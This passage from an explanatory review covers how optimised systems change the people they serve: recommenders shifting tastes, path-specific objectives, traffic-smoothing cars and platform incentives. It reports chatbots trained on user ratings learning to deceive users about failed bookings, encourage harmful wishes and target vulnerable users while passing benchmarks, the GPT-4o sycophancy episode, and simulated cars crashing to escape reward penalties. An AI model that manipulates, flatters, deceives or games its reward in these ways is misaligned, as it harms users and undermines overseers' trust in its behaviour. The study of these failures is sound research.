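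Suppose a viewer's engagement is 0.6 with cooking videos and 0.2 with outrage clips, and the recommender could raise her engagement with outrage clips to 0.9. Counting only her tastes at the time of viewing, outrage clips score 0.9 and cooking videos 0.6. If random recommendations would not have changed her tastes, the penalised score is 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 for outrage clips and 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 for cooking videos.

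Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. If these users' tastes moved in certain directions, their choices became more predictable and more rewarding for the system. The table gives total engagement, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | With current tastes | With original tastes | With tastes from random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
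| Long planning horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by recommending items that users would have got nothing from with their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

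These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used their learned model instead, the penalised recommender still scored much higher on the sum of the three measures, 15.52 against 3.36. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value. With real users, nobody could check such estimates directly, because tastes are not observable.

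### Leaving the change out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if designers find it hard to write a reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. Political beliefs are an example. Let a be the system's action, ā a default action, and Z the delicate part. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z_a), the total reward when Z responds to the action. A path-specific objective maximises

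U(a, Z_ā),

the reward the action would bring if Z had developed as it would under the default.

In one illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path would give it a reward of 10, but a person standing next to a river blocks the way. The long path gives a reward of 1. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot with the path-specific objective values the short path at zero, because it calculates the reward with the person still there, so it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

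A large enough penalty for pushing would also work here, but Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for cases like political beliefs, where nobody can write a satisfactory list of penalties.

They also tried it on Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Over 100 runs, three versions of the method slowed the drift in readers' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Context swapping eventually led to more drift than using no remedy, because it made the recommender more accurate, so readers saw the same topics more often.

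A designer can calculate Z_ā in a simulator. But no experiment on real people can measure it over several steps without further assumptions, because nobody can observe how a reader whose tastes have changed would have clicked if her tastes had stayed the same. The method therefore needs some model of how people change, even though its purpose is to stop the system from exploiting those changes.

### Chatbots trained on approval

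Users can rate a chatbot's answers, which gives it a more direct way to earn reward than changing their tastes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

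| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or change the subject |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

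The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, it appeared even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

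Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to reduce the behaviour in the therapy setting, although they improved the benchmark scores. In the booking setting, the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling.

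Only the advice setting includes every step from changing a person to earning a higher reward. The chatbot persuades someone to try smoking, for example, and her next rating goes up because she enjoys it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the chatbot doesn't need to change people because it finds those who already reward harmful encouragement. A path-specific objective that protected users' tastes would not remove that reward, so removing the incentive to change people is not enough to prevent a system from exploiting them as they are.

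A prominent case with real users came later, on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, reports that OpenAI attributed this behaviour to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other reward signals. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users liked it in comparison tests.

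This is the company's own explanation, but it fits the simulations, at least for flattery. The episode doesn't show that the model changed users in ways that improved its later ratings.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promises to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage answers that people enjoy today and regret next week. But a chatbot rewarded for next month's satisfaction can also gain by changing what will satisfy people next month. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender with the longer horizon changed users' tastes more. A company that lengthens the horizon to reduce flattery may therefore need a preference-shift penalty or a path-specific objective more than before.

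### Changing people by accident

A system with no incentive to change people can still change them. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, even random recommendations altered readers' tastes, because readers grew fonder of whatever they saw. The paper also considers a reader whose favourite articles happen to be ones that would radicalise her. A recommender optimised only for her next click will still show them to her.

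Farquhar and colleagues reply with the example of a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. Removing a system's incentive to change something protects that thing if, like the box, it is vulnerable mainly to deliberate pressure. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to undirected pressure, since most people already face influences in many directions, but they admit that this is hard to prove.

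Road users' habits seem less like the puzzle box. In the earlier junction example, drivers learned that the automated car always stopped if they kept going, although the car was not rewarded for teaching them that. Even if a system had no incentive to change people, the company would have to watch for such reactions after release.

One could go further and reward a system for keeping people as they are. Krueger and colleagues think this would often be worse, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence.

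### Deciding which changes are legitimate

Some systems are supposed to change people. Krueger and colleagues mention a collision alarm, which makes its own prediction false by getting the driver to brake in time. A language course would be useless if it left its students unchanged. Designers therefore have to decide which effects a system may gain from, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

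This decision is still easier than ranking the possible outcomes. The owners of a news site can agree that its recommender should gain nothing from changing how readers vote, even if they disagree about how readers should vote.

A neutral default is harder to choose. If the default is a reader's original tastes, a new interest in politics counts as a departure even if she developed it by talking to friends. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a recommender relying on an outdated picture of her would serve her badly. Random recommendations allow for some change, but hardly anyone chooses what to read at random, so they are a strange standard for what is natural. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, and that their penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

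### A car that ignores its effect on other drivers

Sadigh and colleagues' planner merges ahead of another car because it predicts that the driver will brake. If its designers calculated the reward as though the driver would not brake, the planner's car would wait. The robot that goes the long way round loses out in the same way, because it gets a reward of 1 instead of 10.

Designers could limit the damage by protecting drivers' habits but not their immediate reactions. In the earlier merging example, the driver brakes 88 per cent of the time, so merging ahead has an expected loss of 3.6 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for waiting. If months of such merging made drivers timid enough to brake 95 per cent of the time, the expected loss would fall to 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 seconds. A car that plans far enough ahead would therefore gain 2.1 seconds per merge from having intimidated people. A path-specific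 objective would keep the braking rate at 88 per cent when calculating the value of today's merge. The car would still merge ahead, because 3.6 is less than 4, but it would get no credit for making drivers more timid.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't test their method on driving, and reactions would be hard to distinguish from habits on a real road. Drivers might become timid anyway because cars keep merging in front of them. The car would then observe that they brake 95 per cent of the time and take advantage of it, just as the robot takes the short path once the person is in the river.

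## Do road users adapt to automated cars, and can this be foreseen?

Road data are needed to show whether drivers become more timid or bolder around automated cars, and researchers' views lead to different expectations. Gilbert and colleagues argue in the white paper that exo-feedback does much to determine how traffic behaves, because the rules of the road are incomplete and people amend them as new situations arise. They would expect automated cars to meet reactions that nobody planned for. Trivedi and colleagues would expect the strongest reactions where a car exploits people's habits most. Researchers who model people's reactions would expect enough regularity for a small trial or a good simulator to give a usable forecast. Those who want to remove a system's incentives would worry most about cars that earn reward by changing how other drivers behave.

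A study has to follow drivers over time to show that their habits have changed, rather than just their reactions in a single encounter. Most of the studies below instead compare how people treat automated and ordinary cars during the same period.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In heavy traffic, jams can form without an accident or roadworks. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and further back the cars stop. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb such a wave by slowing down gently. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 21 people drove around a circular track and soon produced stop-and-go waves. When a wave-damping program took control of one car's speed, the variance in speed fell by 50 to 80 per cent and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent. But the track had only one lane, so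 the experiment could not show whether drivers in other lanes would cut into the gap.

A research consortium called CIRCLES tried the idea on a motorway from 14 to 18 November 2022. It put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Paid or volunteer drivers might have behaved unpredictably, so the organisers trained 170 of them in person, with up to 100 on the road at a time. The drivers steered, while software controlled the speed. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central Speed Planner used live traffic data to send each car a target speed, and a program in the car then adjusted its cruise control.

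Jang and colleagues trained one of these programs with reinforcement learning. At each moment its reward was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_sp)² − (c₃/n) Σ E_i − c₄ · 1[h ≤ h_min or h ≥ h_max].

Here a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v_sp the target speed. E_i is the fuel that car i is using, which the formula averages over a line of n cars, the automated car and the simulated human-driven cars behind it. The last term subtracts c₄ whenever the gap h to the car in front is too small or too large. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each penalty.

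The researchers needed five versions to reach a reward and controller that they were willing to put on the road.

| Version | Main change | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Cars crashed to escape the penalties, and left large gaps |
| 2 | One point per time step, and a penalty for gaps outside the limits | Crashes and large gaps continued, and most controllers worsened fuel economy |
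| 3 | Fuel use of the 24 drivers behind, and a longer planning horizon | No crashes, but the car kept the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | A small penalty on the size of the gap | Reasonable gaps |
| 5 (deployed) | A penalty for missing the target speed, and control through the cruise control | Reasonable gaps |

The crashes are a clear case of reward hacking. In version 1 every reward was negative, so a short run could score better than a long one. If each time step scored −0.5, for instance, driving for 500 steps would score −250, while crashing after ten would score −5. The large gaps matter more for exo-feedback because they hold up the drivers behind and lead other drivers to cut in. Jang and colleagues say they limited the gap partly to keep it "socially-acceptable", and partly because a car uses the least energy by stopping.

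They also anticipated a problem like the white paper's example of a fuel-saving car that enrages people by driving too slowly. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the controller that worked best in jams cut average speed by 28 to 34 per cent, so the deployed version switched to a different controller above 60 miles per hour. Both corrections relied on simulation and an idea of what other drivers would tolerate, and neither required predicting exactly how those drivers would retaliate.

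### How the designers dealt with cut-ins

The training simulator had a single lane. A lead car repeated a speed pattern recorded on Interstate 24, and behind it came an automated car and 24 simulated drivers that used the Intelligent Driver Model. Jang and colleagues added a data-based lane-changing model to test whether the controller could cope with cars entering and leaving the lane.

Such a model can show people filling a large gap, probably the most important reaction to a car that leaves one, but the designers fitted it before the trial, so it cannot show commuters learning over several weeks which cars leave gaps. The training runs were also very short. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Trajectory Data* (2024), which describes training on the same recordings, used runs of 50 seconds.

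To run the software on more types of car, the designers removed the distance to the car in front from the inputs of the learned policy they deployed. The policy received only a yes-or-no signal for whether there was a car within about 80 metres. If the car ahead is 60 metres away and another cuts in at 20, the signal stays at "yes". The car's own cruise control still measured the distance and would brake, but the policy could detect cut-ins only through the resulting change in speed, even though the simulated tests had included them.

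In simulation, the finished controller did well where there were traffic waves to smooth. The table shows the change when 4 per cent of cars used it rather than none. The ranges cover two versions of the Speed Planner.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel used per mile | Vehicles getting through | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17 to −23% | +2 to +3% | −2% |
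| Free flow | No change | +1 to +2% | No change |

The car's reward depends directly on how other people drive, because it counts the fuel burned by the drivers behind. A path-specific objective would have to keep the incentive to influence their driving and remove only the incentive to change their long-term habits. The car had little chance of learning to change those habits to increase its reward, because each training run lasted 50 seconds.

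### What the cameras recorded

The controlled cars drove on a 4.2-mile stretch of road where 276 cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Not every morning was usable for the comparison. On Monday most of the cars ran ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. More than 80 Nissans used the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, when the Speed Planner had server problems, and 100 did on Friday.

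Traffic differs too much from day to day for Jang and colleagues to tell how much fuel drivers would have used without the controlled cars, so they compared vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. Speeds varied less close behind one, and vehicles there burned less fuel. On Friday they also measured how widely slower traffic was scattered across combinations of speed and acceleration. Their measure, which is proportional to the square of the area the scatter covers, was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area was therefore about 16 per cent smaller near the controlled cars.

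That is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems, because vehicles near the controlled cars were also slower on average. The fuel measure is a rate at each instant, and slower cars tend to burn less per second even if they save nothing per mile. The controlled cars may also have been in calmer traffic for reasons unrelated to how they were controlled. *CIRCLES*, the project's report to the US Department of Energy, puts their local share of traffic at "upwards of 2%", about half the share in the simulations. Jang and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary and do not claim that the road results confirm the simulated savings.

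*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that one car in the same trial dissipated a stop-and-go wave using a hand-designed controller rather than machine learning. If smoothing changes how other drivers behave in the long run, it could therefore do so without reinforcement learning.

The trial provides very little evidence on whether drivers adapt. The learned controller ran on the main fleet for only three mornings, so most commuters had little chance to get to know it. The road results cover speed, acceleration and fuel, not how often people cut in. Because the average track covers just 311 metres, even with a count of cut-ins, researchers could compare Wednesday's overall traffic with Friday's but could not follow one commuter to see whether she had learned to use the gaps.

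The people inside the cars had a more immediate effect. After feedback from the drivers, the engineers kept the cruise control between 15 miles per hour below the car's recent speed and 5 above it. The designers learned about this human reaction by putting people in the cars and listening to them, as supporters of Reward Reports would recommend. It was also the easiest reaction to learn about, since the drivers, unlike the thousands of people behind them, worked with the engineers.

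### Following an automated car

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) summarises several field experiments on people driving directly behind an automated car. Soni and colleagues found that their 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept closer to automated cars than to ordinary ones. Mahdinia and colleagues tested nine drivers and found that automated cars could make traffic more stable and reduce crash risk and fuel use. With so few participants, a few unusually bold or cautious drivers could change either result.

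Larger sets of recordings also suggest that people follow automated cars more closely, but researchers disagree about whether they drive more steadily. Chung and colleagues cite a comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which the time gap behind automated cars was shorter and less variable. Wen and colleagues also found shorter gaps, but more volatile driving, in recordings from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities. From these studies, a designer could make a reasonable guess about whether people would follow more closely, but would have much less evidence for predicting whether they would brake more smoothly.

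Zhao and colleagues found that drivers behaved differently behind an automated car only if they could recognise it. This makes forecasting harder, because a company that tests an unmarked car learns only how people respond to its movements. Once the company adds a logo and a rack of sensors, people may respond to what they have heard about automated cars, including those made by other companies. Their behaviour could then change even if the car's driving policy stays the same.

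### Cutting in front of a Waymo

The best measurement for the cut-in example comes from Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They searched 25,906 recordings of about nine seconds each from Waymo's cars for drivers who moved into the lane just ahead of another vehicle, and found 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 ahead of a human driver.

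| Measure | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical gap when a vehicle cut in was about two metres smaller ahead of a Waymo than ahead of a human driver. Among cut-ins ahead of vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the gap was still smaller for Waymos, at 7.51 metres against 9.25 for human drivers. The two groups overlap a great deal, however. A random cut-in ahead of a Waymo would have a smaller gap than a random one ahead of a human driver roughly 57 per cent of the time. The very smallest gaps were more common ahead of human drivers.

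Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car that they expect to give way. Others may judge, perhaps correctly, that it is safer to pull in front of a car that brakes reliably. The explanation matters to a company planning how its car should drive. Drivers who are taking advantage might stop if the car became more assertive. But if drivers are responding to its reliable braking, that change could remove the braking that makes the smaller gaps tolerable.

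The two-metre figure calls for caution. The paper defines the minimum distance as the smallest separation during the whole lane change, so it should never exceed the gap at the moment of entry. Yet for cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the median minimum distance is 12.10 metres and the median gap at entry is 7.58 metres, so at least one of these quantities must not match its definition. The median lane change also lasts just 0.6 seconds, close to the detector's lower limit of 0.5, while the example the paper replays in detail takes 2.5 seconds. The detector may be timing only part of the manoeuvre or picking up movements that aren't full lane changes.

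Chung and colleagues studied 7,636 lane changes in the same collection of Waymo recordings. They warn that the collection contains inaccuracies, so they present their work as a method and draw no firm conclusions about traffic. The same caution applies to the comparison by Alhuraish and colleagues, especially because a two-metre difference is less than half the length of a car.

The study also doesn't show how often people cut in. There were 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human drivers as ahead of Waymos, but a simple explanation is that each recording contains one Waymo and often many other cars. The researchers think the difference fits with Waymo's larger following gap providing fewer opportunities to cut in, though a larger gap should provide more. Estimating the sensitivity in the cut-in example would require the number of cut-ins per 100 km at different following distances.

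That number would help to assess the paper's advice that automated cars should allow at least two extra metres in case somebody cuts in. At 45 km/h, a car covers two metres in 0.16 seconds. If each extra second of gap brings four more cut-ins per 100 km, as in the invented figures, the extra two metres would bring 0.64 more per 100 km. A company that retrained its cars on those additional cut-ins might then widen the gap again. The advice is sensible given how drivers behave now, but a company that follows it should measure cut-ins before and after the change.

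### Whether people will learn to exploit a polite car

When Chung and colleagues simulated repeated lane changes, cooperation increased whatever the share of automated cars. This points against the idea that a car that always gives way encourages ever bolder behaviour. The researchers had first sorted recorded drivers into more and less cooperative groups and estimated the payoffs of each kind of behaviour. In about 4 per cent of lane changes for the driver moving over, and 11 per cent for the driver behind, the payoffs formed a social dilemma, in which one driver's tempting choice leaves the two worse off together.

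This gives some reason to doubt that exploitation must spread, but it is a forecast from estimated payoffs, and nobody watched real drivers become more cooperative. The labels are also a matter of judgement, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they treat a slower lane change as a possible sign of cooperation, though it can also block two lanes.

Adam Millard-Ball's 2018 crossing game, as Alhuraish and colleagues summarise it, shows that if an automated car always yields, other road users, such as pedestrians, do best by taking the gap. It therefore predicts that exploitation of these cars will become widespread.

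Suppose a pedestrian would lose ten seconds by waiting for a car to pass, and considers being hit as bad as losing ten million seconds, or about four months. She should step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. These invented figures give the following choices.

| Approaching car | Chance that it fails to stop | Expected loss from stepping out | Her better choice |
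|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 seconds | Wait |
| Automated car | 1 in 10 million | 1 second | Step out |

The safer car therefore gives her a reason to cross in front of it. If many people do so, the car's passengers spend more time stopped, and the company has a reason to change the policy. It would be wrong to restore the old deterrent by making the car hit people more often, but the company could have the car creep forward or stop later, in the hope that pedestrians would be less sure it would stop. The pedestrians' reaction to the car's caution would then have made the car less cautious, completing the loop.

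The prediction depends on pedestrians recognising an automated car, believing that it will stop and being confident that no human driver is about to overtake it. A person who has met three such cars may still wait, while someone who passes fifty a day may step out without thinking. Researchers couldn't observe this learning in a single visit to a test track. Virtual reality makes repeated encounters easy to arrange, but participants know that a virtual car can't hurt them, so they may step out sooner than they would on a street.

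Evidence about drivers cutting in front of automated cars also can't show whether pedestrians adapt. Pedestrians may need far more experience before they change, because misjudging a Waymo may kill them, while a driver may only dent a bumper. A convincing study would count how often people step out in front of cars at the same crossings before a fleet arrives and for months afterwards, and make the same counts at similar crossings without automated cars.

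### When one fleet covers a city

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues expect the number of cars one company controls to matter. While a fleet is small, people can adjust to surprising behaviour or complain about it. If one company's cars filled a city, the company would in effect be deciding which burdens the public should bear, and the same reaction from other road users would affect many more journeys.

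They are particularly concerned about people left out of the system's observations. At a four-way stop, an automated car might consider only its distance from other vehicles and ignore gaze, hand gestures and horns. A cyclist who waves the car through would get no response. She might learn to edge forward instead, because the car responds only to movement. The company's engineers would then have data showing cyclists behaving more aggressively, but no record of the ignored gestures that led to it.

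A company can also try to change the people instead of the car. Gilbert and colleagues quote Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who sat on the board of the self-driving company drive.ai. In 2018 he suggested that developers work with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", rather than build AI that could handle someone on a pogo stick. Under his proposal, the public would adapt so that designers needn't plan for odd behaviour, even when they can foresee it. Gilbert and colleagues argue that this amounts to privatising the road, because people who can't or won't behave as designers specify lose access.

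That judgement seems too strong to apply to every such request. Traffic law already requires pedestrians and drivers to be predictable, and human drivers benefit from that predictability too. The objection is stronger if a city enforces rules mainly because one operator's cars can't handle legal but unusual behaviour. In that case the fleet would have changed the law as well as people's habits, and a simulator that treated traffic law as fixed could not have forecast that change.

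### Navigation apps and residential streets

Software can change traffic without driving a car. In the Reward Reports paper, Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Los Gatos, a Californian town with congested suburban roads. Drivers cause the congestion directly, and routing algorithms contribute by recommending a short cut that works for a few cars but not for many.

A simplified example shows how the loop forms. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes, and a route through a residential street takes 12 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour that use it. The first driver to take the short cut saves eight minutes. As the app sends more cars there, the saving shrinks until, at 800 cars an hour, both routes take 20 minutes and the short cut no longer saves any time, though residents still have the extra traffic.

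An engineer who knew the travel times could have calculated this outcome before releasing the app, assuming only that most drivers would choose the faster route. Like the bank's stable model, the app could predict perfectly at this point and still leave the residents worse off.

The town can react too. Speed bumps that add four minutes to the residential route would halve the traffic, because the two routes would then take equally long at 400 cars an hour. A ban on turning into the street at rush hour could remove nearly all the traffic, provided the app's map included the ban and drivers obeyed it. But if a parallel street takes 15 minutes when empty, the app will start sending drivers there, and the residents of that street may then ask for speed bumps too.

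How well a countermeasure works depends on what the app optimises. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the same traffic model gives different routes depending on whether the aim is to arrive early or to use little fuel. Speed bumps make an app that minimises time less likely to send cars down a street, because they slow the trip. With an app that minimises fuel, the effect would come from the extra braking and accelerating, and it might be stronger or weaker. A town that doesn't know what the app optimises has to try a countermeasure to find out how well it works.

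The app's operator can use travel times to forecast which street will fill up, and which will fill up next if the first closes, but not whether residents will organise, how the council will vote or whether a neighbouring town will object to receiving the displaced cars. It could find out some of this by asking the council before sending 800 cars an hour down the street.

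## Do optimised platforms change what their participants do?

People who earn money through a platform should adapt faster than most road users do. A video creator or a ride-hailing driver can change what she does the same day, and her income may depend on it, whereas a resident who dislikes through traffic has to organise her neighbours before anything changes. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues suggest that recommendations might push YouTube creators towards outrage and conspiracy theories, because these attract attention. Lambert and colleagues expect news editors to write more clickbait if a recommender's designers optimise it for clicks.

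A change in participants' behaviour is a problem with the platform's optimisation only if it happens because of what the platform optimises, rather than because of, say, an election, and if it harms somebody or defeats the platform's own purpose. A creator who responds to a watch-time target by making better videos has adapted just as much as one who turns to conspiracy theories, so adaptation alone is not evidence of a problem.

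### How a recommender can change what creators make

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, treat creators as players in an "exposure game". Each creator decides what to make, and the recommender divides viewers' attention among the results. The recommender describes each viewer c and each video s by a list of numbers. To score a video for a viewer, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, written ⟨c, s⟩. The probability that it shows the viewer creator i's video is

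p_i(c) = exp(⟨c, s_i⟩/τ) / Σ_j exp(⟨c, s_j⟩/τ).

The temperature τ sets how evenly the recommender spreads attention. When τ is close to 0, the video with the highest score gets nearly all the attention. A larger τ gives other videos more of it, as a platform does when it explores what people might like. The squares of a video's numbers must add up to one, so creators can't gain attention just by making every number bigger.

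Suppose half the viewers care only about cooking, (1, 0), and half care only about football, (0, 1). Four creators make mixed videos, such as recipes for match days, represented as (0.71, 0.71). Every video scores 0.71 with every viewer, so each creator gets a quarter of the attention. One creator considers switching to pure cooking videos, which would score 1 with cooking fans and 0 with football fans.

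| Temperature | Her share with mixed videos | Her share with cooking videos |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 (a lot of exploration) | 25% | 22% |
| τ = 0.1 (little exploration) | 25% | 43% |

At the lower temperature, she would win 86 per cent of the cooking fans' attention and lose almost all of the football fans'. The other three then have a reason to specialise too. Eventually two creators make cooking videos and two make football videos, and each gets about a quarter of the attention again. The mixed videos have disappeared, even though viewers' tastes haven't changed and nobody has retrained the recommender.

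This matches Hron and colleagues' general finding that high exploration encourages broadly appealing content, while low exploration leads to specialisation. They also prove that some exposure games have no stable outcome in which every creator sticks to one kind of content. In those games, creators could keep changing what they make even if the platform stayed the same.

The model assumes that creators know what viewers want and what their rivals are doing, and can control exactly how the recommender describes their work. Hron and colleagues consider full control the least realistic assumption, but they point out that popular YouTube creators have detailed statistics and earn more when they get more views, so they can get closer to the best strategy by trial and error. The researchers also calculated what creators would produce for recommenders trained on data from MovieLens and the music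 site LastFM, and again found that exploration strongly affected diversity. These creators were simulated, so the results show what the recommenders reward rather than how real creators behaved.

Specialisation isn't obviously harmful. In the example, cooking fans now get videos that suit them better. Creators can benefit too. In the related model of *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), creators make no profit if they all work in the same genre, but they can make a profit by specialising in different genres, because each genre then has less competition.

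### Better articles with worse headlines

The exposure game has no clickbait in it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each creator choose both how much to invest in quality, q, and how much clickbait to add, g. In one of their examples,

engagement = q + g

reader's benefit = q − g/t + α.

Here t is the reader's tolerance for clickbait and α is the value she gets from a post that took no effort. She ignores any post that would leave her worse off. Quality takes the creator more effort than clickbait does. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those the reader would accept.

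Suppose t and α are both 1 and clickbait costs nothing.

| Post | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clickbait only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Better article with more clickbait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

A creator can beat a plain post by adding clickbait until readers are barely willing to read the result. A competitor can then beat that post only by writing a better article, because readers put up with more clickbait when the article is better. Quality and clickbait therefore rise together, and readers get no benefit from the extra quality.

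If the platform chose at random among acceptable posts, creators would have no reason to invest in either, and the reader would get a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all readers have the same tolerance and α is positive, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than random recommendations. When readers' tolerances differ, either method can be better for them. In theory, ranking by engagement can then even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators who target one type of reader invest little in quality.

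The model also bears on the worry that creators would exploit a published reward. Immorlica and colleagues find that when readers have the same tolerance, making clickbait easier to produce raises the average quality of what people read, because creators put less effort into clickbait and more into the article. They therefore suggest that publishing the metric could help. However, their measure of quality leaves out how much clickbait annoys readers. In the table, the better article has a quality of 0.5 but the reader still gains nothing from it, so the result is a weak argument for publishing the metric if the aim is to help readers.

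Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction on Twitter data, using a tweet's number of favourites as a proxy for quality and its author's apparent anger as a proxy for clickbait. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in personalised feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. For non-political tweets in chronological feeds, it was almost zero. These correlations are weak, and people may favourite a tweet for its anger rather than its quality. The correlations also can't show whether authors became angrier in response to the ranking.

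The tweets came from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,730 people answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. Comparing the two feeds measures *amplification*, or how far the ranking promotes some of the tweets that people have already written. Suppose 20 out of 100 new tweets are angry, and the ranking puts five of those among the ten it shows. The angry share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, although nobody has changed what they write. If people noticed this and wrote 40 angry tweets the next month, that would be adaptation.

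Trivedi and colleagues cite Milli and colleagues, among others, for the claim that recommenders optimised for engagement "produce polarization as a byproduct of success". Comparing feeds can show that a ranking gives people a motive to write divisive posts, but not that they acted on it. To find that out, researchers have to track what people post before and after a ranking changes.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

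Facebook made such a change in January 2018. According to Columbia Journalism Review, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that product teams would stop focusing on helping people find relevant content and instead try to help them have "more meaningful social interactions". He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes how the company scored these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, whether it was grateful or furious. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of a group or strangers. Ignoring those, a post with 1,000 likes would score 1,000 points and a quarrel with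 40 significant comments would score 1,200.

According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had been falling. Tests in August 2018 indicated that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But many of the users the company surveyed that summer felt their feeds had got worse.

In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while posts about animals and self-care struggled. One successful post, about things that white people are "guilty of saying", had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13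 per cent in the first half of the year.

Political parties told Facebook that they had changed their behaviour in response to the platform. According to an internal report by two company researchers in April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and explicitly gave the new ranking as the reason. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

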